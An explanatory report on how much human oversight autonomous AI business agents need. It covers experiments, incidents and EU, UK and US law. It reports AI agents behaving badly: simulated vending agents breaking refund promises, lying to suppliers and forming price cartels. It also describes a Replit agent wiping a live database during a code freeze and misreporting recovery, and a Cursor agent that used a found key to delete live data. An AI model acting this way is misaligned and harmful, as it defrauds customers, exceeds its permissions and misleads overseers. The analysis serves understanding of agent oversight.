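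A company with too many transactions to approve each one can still supervise its agents by checking a sample. The number of checks it needs to estimate an error rate hardly depends on how many transactions it has, so DraftKings can learn as much about its error rate from 3,000 checks that find no errors as the shop can. But an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means one wrong refund a day at the shop and a billion mistakes in a trillion transactions. Maybury asked for governance "that can scale". Anthony Moisant of the job site Indeed, which has 645 million job seekers, suggested constantly testing whether automated processes produce the results the company wants.

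A second argument is that people can make the results worse. Feng and colleagues give this as one reason to build an agent whose user can only observe. If the information is too complex for the user to understand, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. The same thing can happen with simple information if the agent is good enough. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the share of errors a reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if

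**e × d > (1 − e) × f**

If 20 of the shop's 1,000 refunds are wrong and the clerk catches 80 per cent of them, review does more harm than good once the clerk also rejects more than 1.6 per cent of the valid refunds. If a better agent gets only two refunds wrong, the limit falls to 0.16 per cent. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers refused 8 to 14 per cent of harmless requests, though half the requests they saw were unsafe.

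The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which favours the agent. If the agent refuses a valid refund, the customer will complain and the shop can pay it the next day, but the shop may never recover a bank transfer to a fraudster. The formula also assumes that each case has a right answer. Diya Jolly, chief product and technology officer at the accounting software firm Xero, told the same conference that an agent can "go pretty far" when the outcome is deterministic, because the company can test the result, but that taking people out is hard when a decision involves judgement. By that standard, the shop could let an agent match payments to orders unsupervised sooner than it could let one decide whether a crack counts as transport damage.

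Feng and colleagues' other reason is that in some environments an agent's actions have no outside consequences. An agent that replays last month's claims with payments switched off, for example, can make any decision without affecting a real payment. Small stakes can also make supervision unnecessary. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running Claude traded goods on behalf of the company's staff, and one whose user had set a $5 limit offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

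Agents also became much more capable during 2026. With one engineer in charge, they translated Bun, a million lines of code, in 11 days, which would have sounded far-fetched a year earlier. The objection that agents can't work autonomously because they lose track of long jobs gets weaker with each new model.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety and runs businesses with AI managers, goes further. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Anthropic's large test provides decent evidence for this, since the people in it refused fewer than one in seven of the planted commands. If a company's clerks do no better, it loses little by removing them, and may benefit if it stops relying on protection it never had. But the people in the test had no project of their own to protect, and people refuse many more unsafe actions when the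 screen shows them the consequences, so the result is stronger evidence against bad approval prompts than against human reviewers.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing case. Mitchell and Ghosh later co-wrote the paper arguing that oversight degrades the overseer, so they are aware of the limits of human supervision.

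The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the promised benefits and the risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, then considered how each changes as an agent gets more control. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful and, if it is accurate, saves more time. Risks to privacy, safety and security also grow, and mistakes that a person would have stopped after one step can build on each other over several. Feng and colleagues accept this last point, and add that an agent left alone may use a lot of resources to reach a poor result.

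The argument then depends on who controls the code. With most agents, the developers decide which functions exist, so they can stop an agent from contacting outsiders by not giving it a function for that. An agent that writes and runs new code can add functions the developers never considered. Some of these could bypass the controls meant to stop it, so nobody could rely on being able to block its actions.

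Mitchell and colleagues support this with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but those people had a second source of information and time to consult it, which a business clerk with only an order number and an "approve" button does not.

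The paper gives no measured rates of harm, and its conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is in tension with its own finding that agents become more helpful at every level of autonomy. Parts of it are also out of date. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, but by 2026 an agent in San Francisco had a corporate card. They also address the claim that artificial general intelligence could bring large economic gains and help with climate change and hunger, and respond that people should keep some control over it too.

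### Where the two sides disagree

Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" to mean agents "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Feng and colleagues use the term for their observer level. Some real systems are therefore fully autonomous under one definition but not the other.

| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
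| A refund agent with four fixed tools, which a clerk can only watch or switch off | Fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous, because the company chose what the tools can do |
| A coding agent whose user approves every command | Not fully autonomous | Unclear, because it writes and runs code, but within limits |
| A coding agent alone in a sealed test system | Fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous, provided the seal holds |
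| A coding agent alone with keys to live systems | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous if it can get past its limits |

Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about words. At DraftKings, Maybury could run agents like the one in the first row without building anything that Mitchell and colleagues want to ban. Both groups of researchers accept a sealed test system.

Mitchell and colleagues say no one should build an agent that can escape its limits, while Feng and colleagues would allow careful development in a closed environment. That leaves the factual question of whether the limits hold in practice. Mitchell and colleagues disagree more deeply with Andon Labs, which wants whole organisations to run without people in the loop, because they want there to be a person who can always refuse.

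### An AI shopkeeper in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this on a very small business. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

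The shop run by Claudius, an AI agent, lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99 per cent of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 1 April it insisted that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic never worked out why.

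By the second phase, Anthropic had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and the business had spread to New York and London. The company's December report, again titled *Project Vend* (2025), shows that weeks with a loss had become rare. Better models probably helped, but Anthropic also gave the agent a record of what it had paid for each item and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

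Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay, so its purchases still went through a person, who could stop a bad one before any money was spent.

Anthropic also tried having a second agent, a "chief executive" named Seymour Cash, supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message to Claudius, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall by about $64. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and missed many of the same problems.

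People kept rescuing the business informally. One employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. Nobody had the job of catching these errors, and they came to light because the customers worked for an AI company and found the shop entertaining.

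Less friendly customers did far more damage when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a similar kiosk in their newsroom. The kiosk started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that its agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before it went broke. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. The newsroom test is the better guide for a refund desk, which deals with strangers who have money to gain.

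### A shop and a café with no human manager

Andon Labs then gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a real shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's models, had a corporate card, a phone, email and access to the shop's cameras. It hired two full-time employees after short phone interviews. It confirmed that it was an AI when applicants asked, but didn't always mention it otherwise. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports early spending of about $15,000 on stock and sales of about $2,000. When a visitor came in September, the shop had no customers and was still losing money.

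Andon Labs describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". Fortune (2026) reports that people still do the physical work, and that Andon Labs formally employs them and has built in protections for them. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the agent Luna's name, Luna reports making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but Luna's does say that people answer its questions.

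The shop's best-known decision shows how much human involvement can matter. In August 2026, news outlets reported that Luna had become the first AI manager to fire a human worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). According to the commentator Goryachev, Luna recommended dismissal only after someone at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its guidelines and then asked whether the employee was still the right fit. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) notes that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

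So people prompted this decision, approved it and carried it out. Pandey also reports that Luna had warned the employee repeatedly. Its mistake was taking so long to go beyond warnings. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". An approval step can't catch a mistake like that, because an agent that fails to act never asks for approval. At the shop, the agent might similarly forget a refund claim, and the clerk would need a list of old open claims to find it.

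In Stockholm, a Google Gemini agent named Mona started running a café in mid-April 2026 with about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by early May the café had spent more than $16,000, partly on setting up, and taken in $5,700. The agent had bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blames the limit on how much text the model can consider at once, which causes old orders to drop out of view.

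Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, an AI agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could point out such mistakes but couldn't cancel an order, so they displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

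Seven months after opening, the café still wasn't profitable. Most days it recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the fees for running the model equaled or exceeded the takings (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). In the first weeks it had taken in over $200 a day, so some early customers probably came for the novelty. Many cafés with human managers fail too, and Andon Labs has no similar human-managed café for comparison. Because of the budget, Andon Labs knew from the start roughly how much the agent could lose.

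### Better results and worse conduct

Newer models do much better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' standard test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year while dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where models ran competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The competition makes that figure hard to compare with the others, but no model in these reports did nearly as badly as the newsroom kiosk.

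Some of the profit came from bad behaviour. When a simulated customer complained about an expired chocolate bar, Opus 4.6 promised a refund and then didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In the August test, the models began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

A problem that had mostly disappeared in an earlier model can also return in a later one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 used deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. It lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

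In these simulations, the models were told to make money and scored on nothing else, so a model told to follow the law might well behave differently. Claudius's excessive generosity showed up in the accounts as losses, whereas withholding promised refunds makes the accounts look better. A shop that used profit to decide when its agent was ready to work alone could therefore end supervision of an agent that was profitable because it cheated customers. To catch this, the shop would need to compare promised refunds with paid ones and review customer complaints.

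### Two deleted databases

The trials were planned experiments with limited budgets. Agents could do much more harm with two software companies' tools, and in both cases the person in charge was at the keyboard.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was nine days into building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without permission. It nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data.

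Lemkin had authorised work on the app, then withdrawn permission for any changes. That restriction existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had full access to the live data. Lemkin was the only person who could have intervened, and found out after the command had run. The agent later gave panic as its reason, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change anything.

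Nine months later, PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database to a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, bases the account on an interview with the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, and Crane's own post. On 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when its credentials failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

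The agent had no key for that, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. The key gave full access to Railway's controls, including deletion. The test volume and the live volume had the same name, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The command deleted the live database and its backup. Rental companies lost reservations and new customer records, and Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later.

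Crane had authorised work on the test system only and had written safety rules into the project's settings. Crane was also watching at the time, but the whole incident took nine seconds, and Crane learned of it from texts about systems going down. Someone who needs even a minute to understand a command can't stop one that finishes in nine seconds, so watching didn't amount to supervision here.

| Measure | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
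|---|---|---|
| Approval before the command | Would have worked if the prompt had said that live data would be lost | Might have failed if the prompt had shown only the volume's name, which was the same in both systems |
| Narrower access | Would have prevented the loss, because a test key can't touch live data | Would have prevented the loss, because a key without deletion rights can't delete anything |
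| Separate backups | Would not have stopped the deletion; the rollback did recover the data | Would not have stopped the deletion or the outage, but would have saved all but the newest records |

Narrower access is the only measure in the table that would clearly have prevented both deletions, and it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Requiring approval for deletions is also worthwhile, as long as the prompt shows which system the command will affect. Backups need to be stored where the agent's key can't reach them, because PocketOS lost its backup in the same command that deleted its data.

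The PocketOS incident also settles the factual disagreement between the two groups of researchers. The agent was supposed to be in a closed environment, but it got out with one forgotten key, without having to write clever code. The harm that Mitchell and colleagues associate with their highest level can therefore come from an agent well below that level.

Both accounts rely heavily on the people who lost the data, and the cases became famous because they were dramatic. They show how such a loss happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

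### What share trading did first

For decades, trading programs have sent stock orders without a person approving each one. The programs act in a fraction of a second, and firms rely on automatic limits to stop them when something goes wrong. The clearest example of trading without working limits comes from Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described what happened in a 2013 order.

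Knight had updated the software that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that turned it on. When the market opened, the old function began sending orders repeatedly because it no longer detected when customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and within days needed outside investors to rescue it.

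Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too. They intervened before they understood the problem, which is the kind of human intervention that Feng and colleagues worry about.

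Knight had a $2 million limit on total holdings in the account where the unwanted shares built up, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit.

The SEC's *market access rule*, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It doesn't require a person to approve each order. Before an order goes out, the broker's system must check that it won't take the customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit. The system must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, give its surveillance staff immediate reports of trades, and review the whole arrangement every year, with the chief executive's certification.

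The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, but it didn't prevent the loss. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

The refund agent's payments could be limited in much the same way. The shop's cap of $80,000 a day let the midnight fault run for over two hours. The market access rule also covers orders sent over a short period, and the shop could copy that by limiting refunds to $5,000 in any hour, about twice its normal rate. At $600 a minute, the fault would then stop after about eight minutes, even with nobody awake. The payment system could also reject a second refund for the same claim, which would stop this fault at once.

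The comparison works less well for the rest of the agent's job. A computer can total share orders and check them against a limit because each order has a price and a quantity. It can't do the same for an email that admits legal fault or the deletion of a database, because neither has a quantity. A spending limit would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, because deleting the volume cost nothing.

Language-model agents also behave differently from trading programs when something blocks them. Knight's software followed fixed instructions, so a working limit would have stopped it. When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it looked for a key. A limit on an agent therefore has to cover every route to the same result, including another tool, a forgotten password or a helpful colleague. Regulators can do this more easily on exchanges because every order has to pass through a broker, but few businesses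 have a single point through which all of an agent's actions must pass.

Finally, a trading program reads prices and quantities, while an agent reads text from people who may want to mislead it. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters emptied a kiosk by talking to the agent that ran it. A firm can test a trading program on past market data and expect the same orders from the same inputs. An agent may respond differently to the same message on another day, and a customer can keep trying different messages. The shop can reasonably let the agent issue small refunds overnight within hard limits on payments, but it has much less reason to let the agent negotiate compensation during those hours.

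## What the law requires of human involvement

A shop can decide for itself whether its agent may pay small refunds overnight, but it has less freedom over decisions that seriously affect a person, such as who gets a job or a loan. In the EU, the UK and California, a company's duties for these decisions depend on whether a person was genuinely involved, and each legal system tests this differently. None of the tests is the same as asking whether someone can change the outcome before harm is final.

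### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

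A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its methods only in broad terms and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

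Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. They relied on a finding by the German court that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played "a determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision.

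The CJEU reasoned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA would escape the rules because it only prepared the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

The outcome depended on that factual finding about the banks, as a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog notes. A score that lenders often set aside might not count as a decision. The case also involved two separate companies, but a shop may run a screening agent itself and employ the manager who acts on its scores. The concern about circumvention seems just as strong when one company does both, but the judgment doesn't settle that situation.

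### What counts as meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of that version. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The Act also lets a company automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. The company must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

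The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed an answer in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision early enough to affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to alter it
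- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits
- consider the data behind the decision.

The reviewer should review every decision before the company applies it. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The guidance also asks companies to record how the person took part.

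The same Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services than for businesses, which have to show that somebody actually took part in the decision. The intelligence services' decisions count as automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as automated if an observer could have stepped in but never did.

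California defines human involvement in the rules themselves. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes a three-part test for the human reviewer, who must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that the final rules exempt decisions that pass this test. For other significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, companies covered by the state's privacy law have until 1 January 2027 to start giving notice beforehand and, in most cases, offering an opt-out or an appeal to a person.

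An earlier draft of California's rules also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human decision, which would have been close to the SCHUFA approach. The state's privacy agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism. A company therefore avoids California's rules if a careful reviewer makes the decision, even one who gives a lot of weight to a score, but it might still be covered by the EU's.

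### A manager who clicks "reject"

Suppose the shop advertises a job and receives 300 applications. An agent scores them and marks 50 green and 250 red. The manager reads the 50 green applications, which takes about four hours at five minutes each, then selects the 250 red ones and clicks "reject". Reading all 300 would have taken 25 hours.

The ICO found much the same thing when it examined real employers. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, since a manager reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. But managers often seemed unlikely to look at the low scorers. The ICO describes a manager who is trained to review every score but only glances at candidates marked red before rejecting them. It treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, so only the successful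 candidates get a human decision.

| | Does the manager's click count? | What the shop owes the 250 applicants | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably not, if the manager nearly always follows the score | A legal basis in contract, law or explicit consent, plus safeguards such as human review | In force |
| UK | No, on the ICO's reading | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result | Act in force; the ICO's detailed guidance is a draft |
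| California | No, because nobody analysed the output | Notice, and usually an opt-out or an appeal | Companies must comply by 1 January 2027 |

The ICO lets British employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. At the shop, the first option takes about 21 extra hours. The second takes less than two hours if 20 rejected applicants ask for a person to look again.

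But the cheaper option protects only people who ask, and an applicant rarely knows whether the agent misread their CV. The legal charity Public Law Project objected to the reform on similar grounds before it became law, in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. It argued that the reform removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where the decisions used sensitive data.

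Most of the refund agent's work falls outside these rules, since refusing $180 is unlikely to affect a customer as seriously as losing a job or a loan would. According to the ICO, freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud can be significant enough for the rules to apply. A shop agent that labels customers as fraudsters and shares their names with other shops would therefore need much closer legal attention than one that only decides on refunds for coffee grinders. If the payment system has a fixed rule that rejects every refund above $500, the person who set the limit made the decision.

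These tests are stricter than the working test for minimal supervision, which a clerk can pass by checking a sample of frozen credits. If the manager likewise checked only a sample of the red applications, every rejection outside the sample would still count as solely automated under UK law. The difference makes sense because the shop cares about its total losses, while each applicant cares about one decision.

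### Which agents need oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control.

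Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles require nearly the same things as Passi and Singh's four conditions for effective oversight. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action, so a person on the loop could satisfy both. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

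Most business agents aren't high-risk. The category covers certain safety-related uses of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections.

An agent that pays refunds, matches invoices, resets passwords or writes ordinary business software normally falls outside the list. A refund agent that also checks claims for fraud still isn't assessing creditworthiness, and the credit entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A separate part of the Act would still normally require the shop to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI.

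The classification depends on what the system is for, so a very autonomous agent can be outside the category and a simple one inside it. An exemption covers systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks in the listed areas, unless they profile people, as an agent that scores applicants does.

A company can also move an agent into the high-risk category by giving it a new use. If the shop buys a general-purpose agent to answer email and then sets it up to filter job applications, the shop may take on the supplier's duties as well as its own. Agents that run whole businesses could easily enter the category this way, because the employment entry covers recruitment, dismissal and the monitoring of workers' performance. Mona, for example, advertised for staff at the café in Stockholm. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems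 count as high-risk.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for the listed uses, which include recruitment and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, already applies to the shop's screening agent.

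### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

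The correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. A shop could face the same argument if its agent promises a refund that the written policy excludes, although the decision doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot in this case only gave information.

In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no one was aware of their actions or read the terms. A shop therefore can't escape a purchase merely by showing that no one was watching when its agent accepted the supplier's offer.

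Ordinary contract law still decides whether a bargain is enforceable. If a customer tricked the agent into selling a $180 grinder for $1, the shop could probably rely on the rules about mistake or fraud. The 1999 Act also lets individuals undo the effect of an error they made while dealing with an electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, they report it promptly, and they haven't benefited from what they received. This gives a shop a legal reason to have its agent confirm an order with the customer, even if no employee reviews it.

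Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If one of PocketOS's rental companies sued in California over its lost bookings, the rental company would still have to prove its case. PocketOS couldn't argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it could argue that Railway should have asked for confirmation before deleting the data.

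The supplier of an agent may be liable as well as the company that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and others. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The judge found that the applicant had plausibly alleged that the software took part in decisions rather than just applying the employers' criteria. The judge didn't decide whether any discrimination took place.

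Courts have had few chances to rule on agents that take actions. In March 2026, in an early case, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The dispute is about access to a website, so it offers little guidance on who pays when an agent makes an expensive mistake.

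Data protection regulators have taken a position similar to that of the tribunal in Moffatt's case. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on advertising, concludes that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent handle the work. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quotes the regulator's Richard Nevinson as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Both statements express the regulator's position, and a court could disagree with how the regulator applies it.

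### Voluntary guidance and financial firms

Singapore has chosen guidance over legislation. IMDA's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is voluntary, though companies remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do. Under the framework, companies should assess and limit the risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. Besides listing the points that need human approval, it recommends that companies make approval requests easy to understand, train reviewers to recognise common failures, and audit whether the oversight works.

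Financial firms face firmer expectations, mostly because general rules on supervision already apply to them. The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, identifies agents that act without human approval as a risk. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, what systems an agent can enter and how to record its actions. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rule applies whatever technology a firm uses. The market access rule is much more specific about automatic limits, but covers only orders sent to the market.

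Regulators elsewhere also emphasise who is accountable. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority relies mainly on existing rules, including a regime that holds named senior managers responsible for their parts of a business. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover AI agents and make boards and senior management responsible for the risks. The proposed requirements scale with risk, so a bank would need less oversight for an agent that answers routine questions than for one that approves loans.

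An EU directive on lending, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay a loan. The directive doesn't require human involvement unless the consumer asks for it.

### When a legal duty produces only a signature

Requiring human involvement gives companies a reason to have someone click "approve", whether or not that person can judge the decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly couldn't do what the policies expected of them. Green argues that the requirement can make things worse by making a faulty system look safe and letting its makers and buyers shift responsibility for its failures to the person overseeing it, who has little control over them.

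Green studied governments, but there is evidence of the same problem in business. The employers in the ICO's recruitment work had reviewers, dashboards and training, but many couldn't show that anyone had considered the weaker applicants. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Regulators have responded by defining involvement more carefully. The ICO's draft guidance and California's three-part test both require a reviewer who understands the output and has the authority to reject it, so a signature alone doesn't count. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias. UK law also lets employers automate rejections openly, with the required safeguards, instead of pretending that a person decides.

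Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify the choice and show evidence that the planned oversight works. At the shop, that could mean planting some strong applications among the red ones and checking whether the manager finds them. The current rules on automated decisions require a suitable reviewer but not a test like this.

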